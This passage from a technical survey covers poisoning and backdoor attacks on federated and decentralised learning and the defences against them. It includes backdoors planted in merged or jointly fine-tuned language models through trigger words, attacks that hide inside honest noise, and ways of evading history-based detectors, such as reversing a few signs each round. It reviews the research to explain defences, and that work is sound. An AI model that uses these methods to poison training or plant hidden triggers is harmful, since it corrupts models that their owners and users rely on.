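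*Attack of the Tails* (2020) responded to Sun and colleagues by proposing backdoors that are triggered by rare inputs. Honest clients seldom have these inputs, so their training seldom corrects the backdoor. When honest clients did have them, their training erased it. The paper also suggests why limits on update size may fail against a patient attacker, who can insert the backdoor in small parts over a series of rounds.

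### Language models

The early experiments used models with a few million parameters. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models, describes the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored. Recent experiments are similar to the one-round attack but do not repeat it exactly.

The nearest equivalent is model merging, in which a user downloads several fine-tuned versions of the same language model and combines their parameters. This resembles a single round of federated learning with no honest rounds afterwards. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) merged three versions of Llama-3-8B, one of them malicious. An ordinary backdoor worked every time in the malicious version but never in the merged model. The paper's own attack, which enlarges the part of the parameter change that carries the backdoor, succeeded in 92% to 100% of cases across four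 merging methods. Ordinary accuracy was at most 3.4 percentage points lower than in a clean merge.

An older, cruder method with a larger scaling factor also reached 100% but did more damage, cutting the model's accuracy at detecting hate speech from 85.8% to 60.8% under the default merging method. These attackers had only two honest contributors to outweigh, so they needed far less scaling than one client among thousands would.

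In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) compared inserting a backdoor all at once with inserting it in parts. They split a one-billion-parameter language model into four stages and gave the attacker one of them. No averaging diluted the attacker's changes, so it didn't need to scale them up. The backdoor made the model answer dangerous requests that contained a trigger word. When the attacker inserted the whole backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, later safety training erased it. When it added the same change in ten equal parts, one every 25 steps, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of prompts after the safety training. The single insertion also came earlier, so it had to survive more fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference.

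An attacker who doesn't scale its updates needs time to plant a backdoor. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026), 16 participants fine-tuned a language model by exchanging updates with their neighbours, without a central server. One attacker sent unscaled updates in every round to make the others' models refuse any request containing a trigger word. For the first twelve rounds, even the worst-affected honest model refused about as often as it would have without an attack. By the last round, it refused up to 78% of the triggered requests. A single unscaled update would probably have had no noticeable effect.

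Honest training may not completely remove a backdoor from a language model. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studied models that carry out programming tasks, in a setting with one developer instead of many clients. Honest fine-tuning on 5,000 solved tasks reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 49% in one with 3 billion. Another 150 steps of honest reinforcement learning did not reduce the rates further, and they ended at 44% and 55%. A version of the backdoor designed to persist ended at 81% and 74%.

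## Small errors repeated over many rounds

An attacker who takes part in every round can build up a larger error from small updates. In the delivery example, each honest round removes a fifth of any error in w. Suppose an attacker shifts the average gradient by +1 in every round. The first round leaves w 0.1 days too low. The next removes 0.02 days of that error and adds another 0.1, and the error grows until each round removes as much as it adds. w then settles at 3.5 days instead of 4, an error five times that of a single round. With a flatter loss, errors shrink more slowly, so the same shift would move w further.

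The attacker only needs an error small enough to get past the aggregation rule in each round. How small the error must be depends on how much honest gradients differ from one another and on how the rule measures that difference.

### Room in many dimensions

Krum measures the difference between two updates as a single distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all d parameters. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) pointed out that this distance can be the same whether two updates differ slightly in every parameter or greatly in just one.

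If a model has a million parameters and two honest gradients typically differ by 0.01 in each, the distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. A false gradient could equal the honest average in every parameter but one, be off by 7 in that one (700 times the normal difference), and still lie less than 10 from a typical honest gradient. In general, the error an attacker can hide in a single parameter grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters.

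El Mhamdi and colleagues tested this attack on a network that reads handwritten digits, with 30 honest performers and 27 attackers. The attack lasted 50 rounds. Under both Krum and a rule that picks the update with the smallest total distance to the others, the model had still not recovered after another 950 rounds of honest training. In a test with nine attackers, lowering the initial learning rate from 1 to 0.2 let both rules withstand the attack, but the model learned more slowly.

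Their remedy, Bulyan, first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates, where f is again the number of attackers to guard against. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4f selected values closest to the median. This needs at least 4f + 3 performers. With nine attackers among 39 performers, the model did as well as if the server had averaged only the honest gradients. Bulyan keeps the result for each parameter within roughly the normal spread of honest values, which stops an attacker from hiding one huge error but still lets it hide a small error in every parameter.

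### Errors no larger than the noise

*A Little Is Enough* describes an attack that fits inside the honest spread. For each parameter, every attacker sends the same value:

v = mean + z · σ

The mean and the standard deviation σ are those of the honest performers' values for that parameter, and z sets the size of the error. The error accumulates because it has the same sign in every round.

Against the median, the attackers choose z so that a few honest values probably lie beyond their own value, v. Suppose 24 of 50 performers are attackers. If two honest values are larger than v, the two middle values both come from attackers, and the median is v. In a normal distribution, 96% of values lie below the mean plus 1.75σ, so the paper sets z = 1.75 and expects two of the 50 values to lie beyond v. This z is too high, because only 26 performers are honest and on average about one of them will be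 that far out. Lowering z to about 1.43 raises the expected number to two. The paper's experiments used a z of at most 1.5.

Krum fails for a different reason. Honest gradients scatter in different directions, so they are far from one another, while the false update stays fairly close to the centre. If the noise is independent and equally large in every parameter, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ². Between a false update and an honest one it is about (1 + z²)dσ², which is no larger if z is at most 1. The attackers' updates are also identical, so the distances between them are zero. With 51 performers, ten attackers and z = 1, Krum scores each update by adding up its 39 smallest squared distances to the others, and picks the update with the lowest score. A false update scores about 60dσ² and an honest one about 78dσ², so Krum picks a false one.

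The experiments on CIFAR-10 used 51 performers, about 20% of them attackers, and z = 1. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy.

| Aggregation rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The plain average did best because it dilutes the attackers' error with every honest value. The robust rules discard many honest values, which gives the attackers more weight. Under Krum, attackers cut accuracy by a third even when they made up only 5% of participants. But switching to the plain average wouldn't solve the problem, since one attacker could send a huge update while the others continue with small ones.

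Smaller errors are enough to plant a backdoor. With z = 0.2, 12 attackers trained the model to give a chosen answer whenever an image had a bright square in one corner. The model gave that answer for more than 80% of marked CIFAR-10 images under trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, compared with 7% under the plain average. Accuracy on unmarked images fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, which a requester training a new model might not notice.

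### A limit for rules without memory

A better filter for single rounds would not solve the problem. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved a limit for all training methods that ignore who sent each gradient. These methods are permutation-invariant, meaning that the result stays the same if the gradients in each round are shuffled among the performers, even with a different shuffle every round. Every memoryless rule, including Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, has this property because names carry no information within a single round.

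For any permutation-invariant method, there is a training problem with a single-bowl loss on which

expected loss after t rounds − lowest possible loss ≥ c · δσ²/μ

Here c is a fixed positive number and δ is the attackers' share of the performers. The variance σ² is the average squared distance between an honest gradient and the true one. The curvature μ measures how steeply the bowl rises from its lowest point, and equals 2 in the delivery example. Since t doesn't appear on the right-hand side, training longer doesn't lower this floor, but using more examples per gradient does, because it reduces σ². The theorem also requires at least about 600 performers when 10% are attackers and training lasts a million rounds.

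The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose there are 1,000 performers, a single parameter x, and both σ and μ equal 1. In the first situation, everyone is honest. A performer's gradient is usually x, but 1% of the time it is x − 10, perhaps because the performer has drawn a rare example. The average gradient is x − 0.1, so the loss is lowest at x = 0.1. In the second situation, honest gradients are always x and the loss is lowest at x = 0, but 60 performers are attackers, and in each round about ten of them send x − 10.

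In both situations, the server receives about 990 copies of x and ten of x − 10. The number of rare gradients varies, but there is at least a 50% chance that it never exceeds 60 in any round, in which case the attackers can imitate it exactly. A method that ignores workers' names must then give the same answer in both situations, and that answer will be at least 0.05 from the right one in one of them.

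If the server knew which performer sent each gradient, it could tell the two situations apart. After 1,000 rounds, a typical performer in the first situation would have sent about ten rare gradients, while 940 performers in the second would have sent none.

This works only if the attackers are the same participants throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the attackers' identities can change every round, the error floor applies to every algorithm, even those that keep records. They suggest registering participants in advance so that nobody can pose as someone else. Dorfman and colleagues showed that training can tolerate occasional changes, using a method that doesn't require knowing what fraction of participants are attackers.

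### Averaging each performer over time

A server can expose a small bias by averaging each performer's results over many rounds. Suppose an attacker adds 0.5σ to the correct value of a parameter in every round. In a single round this error does not stand out, because about 62% of honest values are further than that from the mean. Averaging over 100 independent rounds reduces the standard deviation of an honest performer's result from σ to σ/√100 = 0.1σ. The attacker's bias is still 0.5σ, which is now five standard errors from the mean. An honest performer would be that far from the mean by chance less than once in a million times.

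An attacker who biases every parameter can also be detected by distance once each worker's updates are averaged over many rounds. In one round, an update with a bias of 0.5σ and no other noise is only half as far from the centre as an honest update. After 100 rounds, the attacker's average is five times as far from the centre as an honest worker's, and a rule such as Krum can reject it.

Training complicates this, because the model changes and old gradients describe an earlier version of it. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore use worker momentum, a running average that gives recent rounds more weight. Each performer i keeps a vector mᵢ, updates it with its new gradient gᵢ, and sends mᵢ to the server instead of the gradient:

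mᵢ ← β · mᵢ + (1 − β) · gᵢ

With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients, and with β = 0.99, roughly the last 100. If the true gradient stays the same, the noise in an honest worker's average shrinks to about 23% of σ in the first case and 7% in the second. A bias of 0.5σ is then about two standard deviations of that noise with β = 0.9 and about seven with β = 0.99.

Attackers can still send any vector instead of their true momentum. To remain hidden, though, they have to stay within the narrower spread of honest momentum vectors, so at β = 0.99 the error they can introduce shrinks to about 7% of what it would be without momentum. Momentum limits the damage but does not identify the attackers. The server's rule doesn't need to keep a record of earlier rounds, because the performers' own averages already include them.

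Karimireddy and colleagues proved that worker momentum with a suitable robust rule removes the floor when all performers draw their data from the same distribution. The average squared length of the true gradient, which is zero at a minimum, shrinks in proportion to

σ · √((1/n + δ) / T)

where T is the number of rounds. With 100 performers and δ = 0.1, this is about 3.3 times as large as without attackers, so training needs about 11 times as many rounds to reach the same value. Adding more performers reduces 1/n but not δ.

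### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed an aggregation rule called centered clipping. It starts from the previous round's result v, and measures how far each update xᵢ is from v instead of from zero:

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

The server accepts differences up to the radius τ in full and shortens larger ones to length τ. For example, nine honest workers might each send a gradient of 1 and an attacker might send −19, with v = 0.8 and τ = 1. Each honest gradient differs from v by 0.2 and counts in full, while the server shortens the attacker's difference from −19.8 to −1. The new result is 0.8 + (9 × 0.2 − 1)/10 = 0.88.

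The computation grows in proportion to the number of performers, n, whereas Krum's grows with n². The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the experiments suggest, because it covers at most 10% attackers and includes a constant of 4,000. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) points out that the proof also ties the radius to the spread among honest performers, which the server doesn't know. The choice of radius seems to matter less in practice, since Karimireddy and colleagues found stable accuracy with radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000.

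Their main experiments trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 performers. Most tests had five attackers, and one had 11. Without momentum, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* clearly reduced accuracy under every robust rule, including centered clipping. Momentum generally improved all the rules. Centered clipping did best in almost every test, and with momentum it came close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

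Later experiments mostly agree about momentum:

- *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) tested a variant of momentum against several attacks, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*. It converged reliably with centered clipping but could not make up for an unsuitable aggregation rule.
- *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) added random noise to protect users' privacy, which also gives attackers more room. Here the server kept the momentum. Turning it off reduced accuracy sharply, by more than 30% in extreme cases.

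Centered clipping does not stop every attack. *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) cites later work in which Ozfatura and colleagues designed attacks to defeat it.

Momentum is only one way to use history. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) lists several other ways around the limit, including reputation scores, redundant computation and random checks. Some methods expel performers with suspicious records, though Karimireddy and colleagues consider permanent expulsion risky.

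### Rounds with only some performers

When a server picks only some of the performers for each round, attackers may by chance be the majority in a round. If 20 of 100 performers are attackers and the server picks ten at random, at least six of the ten are attackers in about one round in 250. The server cannot protect such a round with a rule that uses only the ten updates.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) deals with this by storing each performer's latest momentum and including it in rounds where that performer is absent. Every round then has an honest majority, because the whole group does. The stored vectors are out of date, so the method has to correct for the extra variance they cause.

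Another approach, clipping, limits how far a single round can move the model. In *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), attackers waited until they had a majority and then tried to return the model to its starting point. None of the robust rules withstood this attack without clipping, but a method that combined clipping with gradient noise reduction converged to the exact solution of a simple test problem. Clipping helps here because attackers rarely get a majority.

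### Robust rules without attackers

Robust rules can also cause lasting errors when everyone is honest. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of performers each have a gradient of +1 or −1, with equal probability. The true average is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many performers there are, though these errors tend to cancel over many rounds.

Small errors don't cancel over many rounds when the data are unbalanced. In an experiment with 16 honest performers, half of the handwritten digits belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on. Each performer used one image per round. Gradients for the same digit resemble one another, so the median and Krum kept choosing gradients for the two most common digits. The resulting models reached about 75% accuracy, the same as a model that recognises only those two digits. The trimmed mean and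 centered clipping did not have this problem.

Skewed data cause a similar bias. In another of the paper's examples, the honest values have a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, and adding performers would not close the gap. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that this is likely in language tasks, where a few extreme values often dominate the gradients. They consider median-like rules adequate for standard image recognition with many examples per gradient.

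*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) cites a proof that any rule built to withstand b attackers among n performers can err even if all are honest. In the worst case, its squared error is at least b / (n − b) times the variance of the updates. For ten performers and b = 1, this minimum is 1/9, compared with 1/8 when an attacker is present. The requester therefore risks almost as much error when everyone is honest as when one performer attacks.

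### When honest performers differ

Averaging over time reduces random noise but not lasting differences between performers. A hospital with unusual patients may return gradients that differ from the average by 0.5σ in every round. After 100 rounds, its average gradient is five standard errors from the overall average, the same as the attacker's. Tracking performers across rounds therefore makes it easier to detect that one is different, but not to tell whether it is dishonest.

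Ruan and colleagues calculated how much each kind of difference contributes to the error that remains after long training. They describe the quality of an aggregation rule by κ, the worst-case ratio of its squared error to the variance of the honest updates. Without momentum, the remaining squared length of the gradient is on the order of

(κσ² + κG²) / (1 − κB²)

and with worker momentum it is

κG² / (1 − κB²)

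G measures how far the honest performers' true gradients differ even at the best shared model, and B measures how much the differences grow as the overall gradient gets longer. Momentum removes the part caused by noise, σ², and leaves the part caused by different data. Neither formula can be improved for rules in general, but the proof uses an artificial rule that errs in the same direction every round, so a particular rule may do better.

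Their experiments with 17 performers follow the same pattern. When all were honest and had similar data but noisy gradients, momentum brought the robust rules close to the plain average. When the data differed greatly and the noise was low, momentum made almost no difference. With four attackers, noisy gradients and very different data, momentum helped against every attack they tried, including the one from *A Little Is Enough*. Accuracy was still lower than when averaging only the honest performers.

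Malinovsky and colleagues found a similar effect with Muon, a recent training method that rebalances each matrix in an update so that a few directions don't dominate. They combined it with worker momentum and a robust rule. Eight of the 25 performers attacked by sending a negative multiple of the honest average. The image classifier reached 90.1% accuracy when the honest performers had similar data, but only 69.1% when their data differed greatly.

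In another test with very different data, five attackers adapted to the defence. Overall accuracy fell from 88.0% to 74.0%, but accuracy on the worst-recognised class of images fell from 72.4% to 25.1%. A requester who looked only at overall accuracy would miss most of the damage to that class. Muon still did better than the three alternatives tested with the same robust rule, the best of which reached 41.3% overall accuracy under this attack.

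### Robustness against learning

Raynal and Troncoso argue that the conflict between limiting attackers and learning from honest participants is fundamental. They begin with rules that accept any update within a fixed distance τ of a reference. Attackers need about D/τ rounds to move the model a distance D. Lowering τ slows them down, but it also slows honest learning.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, 18 honest participants trained a model alongside two attackers who wanted to set every parameter to zero. The participants exchanged updates directly and clipped each one they received to within a distance τ of their own. With τ = 0.5, neither the honest participants nor the attackers made much progress in 50 passes through the data. With τ = 5, the model learned quickly without an attack, but the attackers gained almost complete control when present. Letting the participants calculate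 τ from the updates they received made matters worse, because attackers could almost triple it.

The estimate of D/τ rounds assumes that honest updates don't pull the model back, though they do in the delivery example. In these experiments, the attackers removed that pull by cancelling everyone else's updates, as in the one-round attack on the plain average.

A test on medical data shows how such an attack can escape notice. Ten participants, two of them attackers, trained a model to predict diabetes. Under all three robust rules, the final models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient. Most patients in the test data did not have diabetes, so the models' error rate was only 32%, as good as the best result in the study that proposed the system.

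A more general theoretical argument is that a participant able to perfectly separate harmful updates from helpful ones would have nothing to learn from the others. It could generate candidate updates, keep the ones that pass, and build a good model alone. Participants who need help lack the knowledge to judge it. For example, a hospital that has never seen a certain tumour can't test whether an update about that tumour is correct.

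Raynal and Troncoso found the same trade-off in rules that test each update on the participant's own data. They counted an update as harmful if it made the model worse on the full data. A participant with 10% of the digit data accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates under one rule and 36.9% under another. Everyone in this experiment was honest, and an attacker who designed updates to pass the test would probably get more harmful ones accepted.

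The theorem about distance rules out perfect detection, which is a very high standard. According to the proof sketch, generating and testing candidates could also take far too long in practice. A rule that lets through a small, bounded error can still leave participants better off than if they trained alone, and Ruan and colleagues provide this kind of guarantee. Raynal and Troncoso accept that some risk of manipulation may be tolerable in advertising, but not in medicine or self-driving cars.

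Their argument also assumes that participants collaborate to learn from one another's data. It is weaker for a requester who already has all the data and lacks only computing power.

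## Fake clients that push in one fixed direction

The error floor for memoryless rules is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how much damage an attacker does in practice over many rounds. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) tests this with an attack called PoisonedFL. Its fake clients have no data and do no training. They push each parameter in its own fixed direction, up or down, every round until the model is useless and its owner abandons it.

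### Attacks that cancel themselves

Xie and colleagues first looked at why earlier attacks did little harm to defended servers. They trained a digit classifier with the trimmed mean as the defence and one fake client for every five genuine ones. In each round they measured the flipping rate, the share of parameters that a fake client pushed in the opposite direction from the round before.

The MPAF attack pulls the model towards a random model that the attacker picks at the start. Its flipping rate was always above 35%, probably because the pull on a parameter reverses once the parameter passes its target. The Fang attack calculates a new update each round to drag the result away from where honest clients would take it. For roughly the first 1,000 rounds, its flipping rate was about 10% and the model made many errors. The rate later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

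A push that keeps changing sign mostly undoes itself. Suppose each push moves a parameter by a. After 900 pushes with independent random signs, the parameter is typically √900 × a = 30a from where it started. After 900 pushes with the same sign, it has moved 900a. For flipping rates in between, suppose each sign flips with probability p from one round to the next, regardless of earlier flips. The typical drift after T rounds is then about

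a · √(T · (1 − p) / p)

| Flipping rate | Typical drift after 900 rounds |
|---|---|
| 50% (independent signs) | 30a |
| 40% | 37a |
| 35% | 41a |
| 10% | 90a |
| 0% | 900a |

Even a 10% flipping rate costs the attacker nine tenths of the distance.

The table leaves out honest clients, whose updates pull the model back. In the delivery example, steady pushes of 0.1 days in one direction led to an error of 0.5 days. If the pushes had random signs, the typical error would be 0.17 days. Pushing in one direction therefore triples the error in this example, rather than multiplying it by 30, though the increase is larger where the loss is flatter.

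Fang's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Late in training, honest updates also become smaller and more scattered, which could weaken the attack in other ways.

### One random sign pattern

PoisonedFL starts by choosing +1 or −1 at random for each parameter. In every round, each fake client then sends

update = k ⊙ s

Here s is the list of signs, k is a list of sizes, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The attacker keeps s fixed and adjusts k so that the sizes stay similar to those of honest updates, which it estimates from recent changes in the shared model. It also checks how often the signs of the model's changes match s. If they match no more often than chance would predict, the server is probably filtering out the fake updates, so the attacker makes them smaller. The attacker needs only the models that the server sends to all clients, not knowledge of the defence or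 of any honest client's data or updates.

A random direction is enough because the attacker only wants to ruin the model. Xie and colleagues observed that moving an accurate model's parameters far enough in a random direction reduces its accuracy to nearly that of random guessing.

Their main tests had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones. A tenth of the clients took part in each round, and training lasted thousands of rounds. They compared PoisonedFL with seven other attacks, five of which had access to every genuine client's update. Some of the eight defences have not come up before:

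- Multi-Krum averages several updates chosen by Krum's method.
- FLTrust weights updates by their similarity to one that the server computes from a small, clean set of examples.
- FLAME groups clients by the direction of their models and removes suspicious groups.
- FLCert trains separate models on ten groups of clients and takes a majority vote.
- FLDetector removes clients whose updates don't fit their own history.

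The table gives error rates on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on the task of sorting shoppers into 100 types by their purchases. "Best rival" means the most damaging of the seven other attacks.

| Defence | Digits: no attack | Digits: best rival | Digits: PoisonedFL | Purchases: no attack | Purchases: best rival | Purchases: PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.8% | 75.3% | 11.1% | 17.0% | 73.6% |
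| Median | 4.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% | 16.7% | 50.2% | 70.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 88.7% | 8.4% | 70.0% | 53.9% |
| Norm clipping | 2.3% | 31.0% | 90.3% | 8.3% | 26.0% | 70.7% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 12.6% | 88.7% | 21.5% | 65.2% | 67.3% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 4.3% | 88.6% | 12.3% | 22.5% | 28.1% |
| FLCert | 3.3% | 6.5% | 88.1% | 18.3% | 40.1% | 43.6% |
| FLDetector | 4.7% | 99.7% | 90.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 99.4% |

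Random guessing gives a 90% error rate on the digits. On the other three data sets (CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, and handwritten characters in 62 classes), PoisonedFL raised the error rate to at least 70% against every defence tested. It did more damage than any rival attack in 32 of the 40 combinations of data set and defence. In six others, PoisonedFL and at least one rival both made the model about as bad as guessing or worse. A rival did more damage in the remaining two.

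The defences weakened individual pushes without stopping them. On the purchase data, about 32% of the fake updates got past Multi-Krum and 44% got past FLAME. FLTrust gave fake updates about the same average weight as genuine ones.

The best evidence that direction matters comes from tests with norm clipping, which caps every update at the same length. On CIFAR-10, fake clients that sent huge random vectors left the error rate at 34.7%, about the same as without an attack, while PoisonedFL raised it to 90.0%. Part of the difference may come from agreement among the fake clients within each round. MPAF also reached 90.0% in this test, so an attack can succeed without a fixed sign pattern.

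An attack can move the model further and still cause fewer errors. Under the trimmed mean on the purchase data, PoisonedFL moved the model about ten times as far as Fang did, but Fang caused more errors. Fang pushes against what the honest clients have learned, which does more damage per step than pushing in a random direction, but it had to see their updates to do this.

A later test by other researchers, in *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), found much less damage. It compared PoisonedFL with their own attack, also using 20% fake clients. On the digits, PoisonedFL reduced accuracy by 8 percentage points under the median, 14 under the trimmed mean and 4 under FLAME, compared with 82, 87 and 86 in the original experiments. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy by 38 points under the median and 51 under the trimmed mean, but only 3 under Multi-Krum.

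The new CIFAR-10 test had 50 clients and 255 rounds, compared with 1,200 genuine clients and 10,000 rounds in the original. The attack works by accumulation, so it had far less time to take effect. But even when Mouri and colleagues used 50,000 clients, 500 of them per round, the losses were only 15 points under the median, 22 under the trimmed mean and 6 under FLAME. PoisonedFL's near-total success therefore seems to depend on the training set-up.

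### How many clients an attacker can control

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that research on poisoning assumes attackers control far too many clients. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. At the paper's price of about $25 per phone, buying that many would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could instead infect other people's phones, but would have to evade security software and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Someone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

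They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for attackers who only falsify training data, and suggest 0.01% for attackers who break into devices and alter the updates directly.

At these shares, even the plain average resisted the attacks fairly well. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with false data and to 82.9% with altered updates. Altered updates did more harm on purchase data, where accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.4%. For handwritten characters, the paper inconsistently reports the loss from altered updates as 10 points in the introduction and about 2 in the results. Under robust rules, including simple clipping, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point.

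Attackers this rare are absent from most rounds. If they make up 0.01% of clients and the server picks 50 clients per round, about one round in 200 includes an attacker. Real systems may pick up to 5,000 clients per round, in which case about two rounds in five would include one, though clipping would limit the attacker's update to a tiny share of the average.

Shejwalkar and colleagues measured damage by the best accuracy the model reached at any point in training, which can hide a slow attack that ruins the model later. They tested slow poisoning separately, over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% attackers. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy with clipping fell by less than 5%. But the attacks in this test predate PoisonedFL and did not push in one fixed random direction.

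Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL with fake clients numbering 1% to 20% of the genuine ones. At 5% on CIFAR-10, it defeated every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Neither paper tested a fixed-direction attack at 0.1%. A longer attack wouldn't necessarily make up for having so few clients. In the delivery example, an attacker with one hundredth of the clients would cause one hundredth of the error, however long the attack lasted.

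Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker adds fake clients, so there is no need to break into phones. One laptop can run software that imitates many Android phones. This makes PoisonedFL plausible in a small, open system, where 240 fake accounts might be enough. But for the keyboard, an attacker would need ten million accounts for fake clients to equal just 1% of the genuine ones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that deployed systems already block fake accounts, and argue that a company that lets in millions of them should fix its identity checks before using federated learning. Mouri and colleagues also note that fake clients would have to get past any verification. The disagreement is largely about how hard it is to obtain an identity, and that difficulty matters even more in networks that pay their participants. Xie and colleagues accept that their attack is harder to use among banks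 or hospitals, which usually verify one another before they train together.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested an identity check that rejected every update from an unapproved client. The model scored 0.873 under this attack and 0.874 without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The check did not protect against approved participants. When the largest one reversed its training labels, one of three runs ended at 0.480. When the two largest did so, two of three runs ended near 0.2, which means the model's predictions were mostly backwards.

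### Detecting a push from a client's history

FLDetector, the only one of the eight defences designed to check each client's history, stopped both MPAF and Fang on the digits. But it classified every PoisonedFL client as genuine, because it looks for clients that behave inconsistently, and these behaved very consistently.

Xie and colleagues therefore tried the opposite test, in which the server counted how often the signs in each client's updates changed over recent rounds and removed the group with the fewest changes. This reliably caught the original attack. They then adapted the attack so that each fake client reversed a few randomly chosen signs in each round. Once it reversed more than about 8%, the test caught none of the fake clients, and the attack still ruined the model. Reversing so few signs weakens the attack only slightly. Even if the reversed pushes were at full strength, 900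 rounds would produce a drift of 756a.

Limiting how far the model could move in total reduced the error rate, but the rate stayed high because the model was still moving in the attacker's direction.

A defence that adds up each client's updates should be harder to evade than one that counts sign changes. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (2026) uses one such defence, SafeguardSGD, which keeps running sums of each client's updates over 10 and 30 rounds and removes any client whose sums drift too far from the centre of the group. A fake client's push of size a per round still adds up to about 25a over 30 rounds if the client reverses 8% of its signs, whereas random deviations of the same size typically add up to about 5a.

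The experiments in that paper favoured the defence, because the same client attacked throughout and all clients had similar data. With more varied data, the server might also remove honest clients.

Other recent defences look for sudden changes in a client's behaviour:

- Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, compare each update with a running average of the same client's earlier ones. Their attackers planted a backdoor by poisoning every third round, which made their behaviour uneven. PoisonedFL's steady updates would probably pass this comparison, although the system also looks for clients that resemble one another.
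- Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, predict each client's update from its recent history. They first designed an attack that reduced accuracy on the digits from 92.6% to 9.2%, despite an older defence that also tracked clients' histories. Their own method found the attackers and restored accuracy to about 90%, with at most a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. It did so by estimating what the updates would have been without the attack.
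- *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) monitors the losses that clients report and reduces the influence of suspicious clients for several rounds. It caught a client whose false reports produced sudden jumps. A fake client that reported a smooth, believable decline might escape notice.

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites PoisonedFL as a reason for defences to keep records across rounds. It also warns that malicious clients can disconnect and return with a new strategy. Defences that track clients therefore depend on identity checks.

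Large systems have a further problem because each client takes part so rarely. With 34,000 clients and 50 picked per round, a typical client is picked once every 680 rounds, so the server would need about 20,000 rounds to collect 30 updates from it.

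## Collusion between performers

Performers collude when they coordinate the wrong results they return. PoisonedFL's fake clients do this by all pushing the model in the same direction. Performers can also coordinate to hide an attack, either by dividing it into parts too small to stand out or by giving the same wrong answer to a requester who compares their results.

Attackers can divide an attack among themselves because the server's average depends only on the sum of the updates. In the earlier example with ten performers, a lone attacker had to send −19 to turn an average of 1 into −1. Four attackers can do the same by sending −4 each, since with six honest gradients of 1 the average is then (6 − 16)/10 = −1. Each false update is only 5 away from the honest value, instead of 20.

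### The distributed backdoor attack

In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided a backdoor trigger among several clients. For handwritten digits, the trigger was four short white bars near the top-left corner, and the attackers wanted the model to classify any digit with these bars as a 2. A lone attacker would train on images with all four bars. In the distributed attack, each of four clients adds a different bar to some of its images and labels them 2. The averaged model responds to the complete trigger even though no client trains on it.

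A client that teaches the model one bar probably has to change the model less than a client that teaches it all four. To test this, Xie, Huang and colleagues measured how far each false update was from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. On the digits, the four attackers' average distances were between 1.03 and 1.48, compared with 2.57 for a lone attacker. The gap was proportionally smaller on CIFAR-10, where the four attackers' distances were between 148 and 175 and the lone attacker's was 196. RFA, a defence that replaces the average with the geometric median, therefore gives each of the four attackers' updates more weight than the lone attacker's.

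The experiments compared the distributed backdoor attack with a lone attacker's in two settings. In the single-shot setting, which shows how long a backdoor lasts, each attacker sends one update, scaled up as in model replacement. On the digits, four attackers, each with part of the trigger, sent their updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the lone attacker sent the complete trigger in round 18. Both backdoors worked well at first. After 50 rounds, the distributed backdoor still had an 89% success rate, compared with 21% for the lone attacker's.

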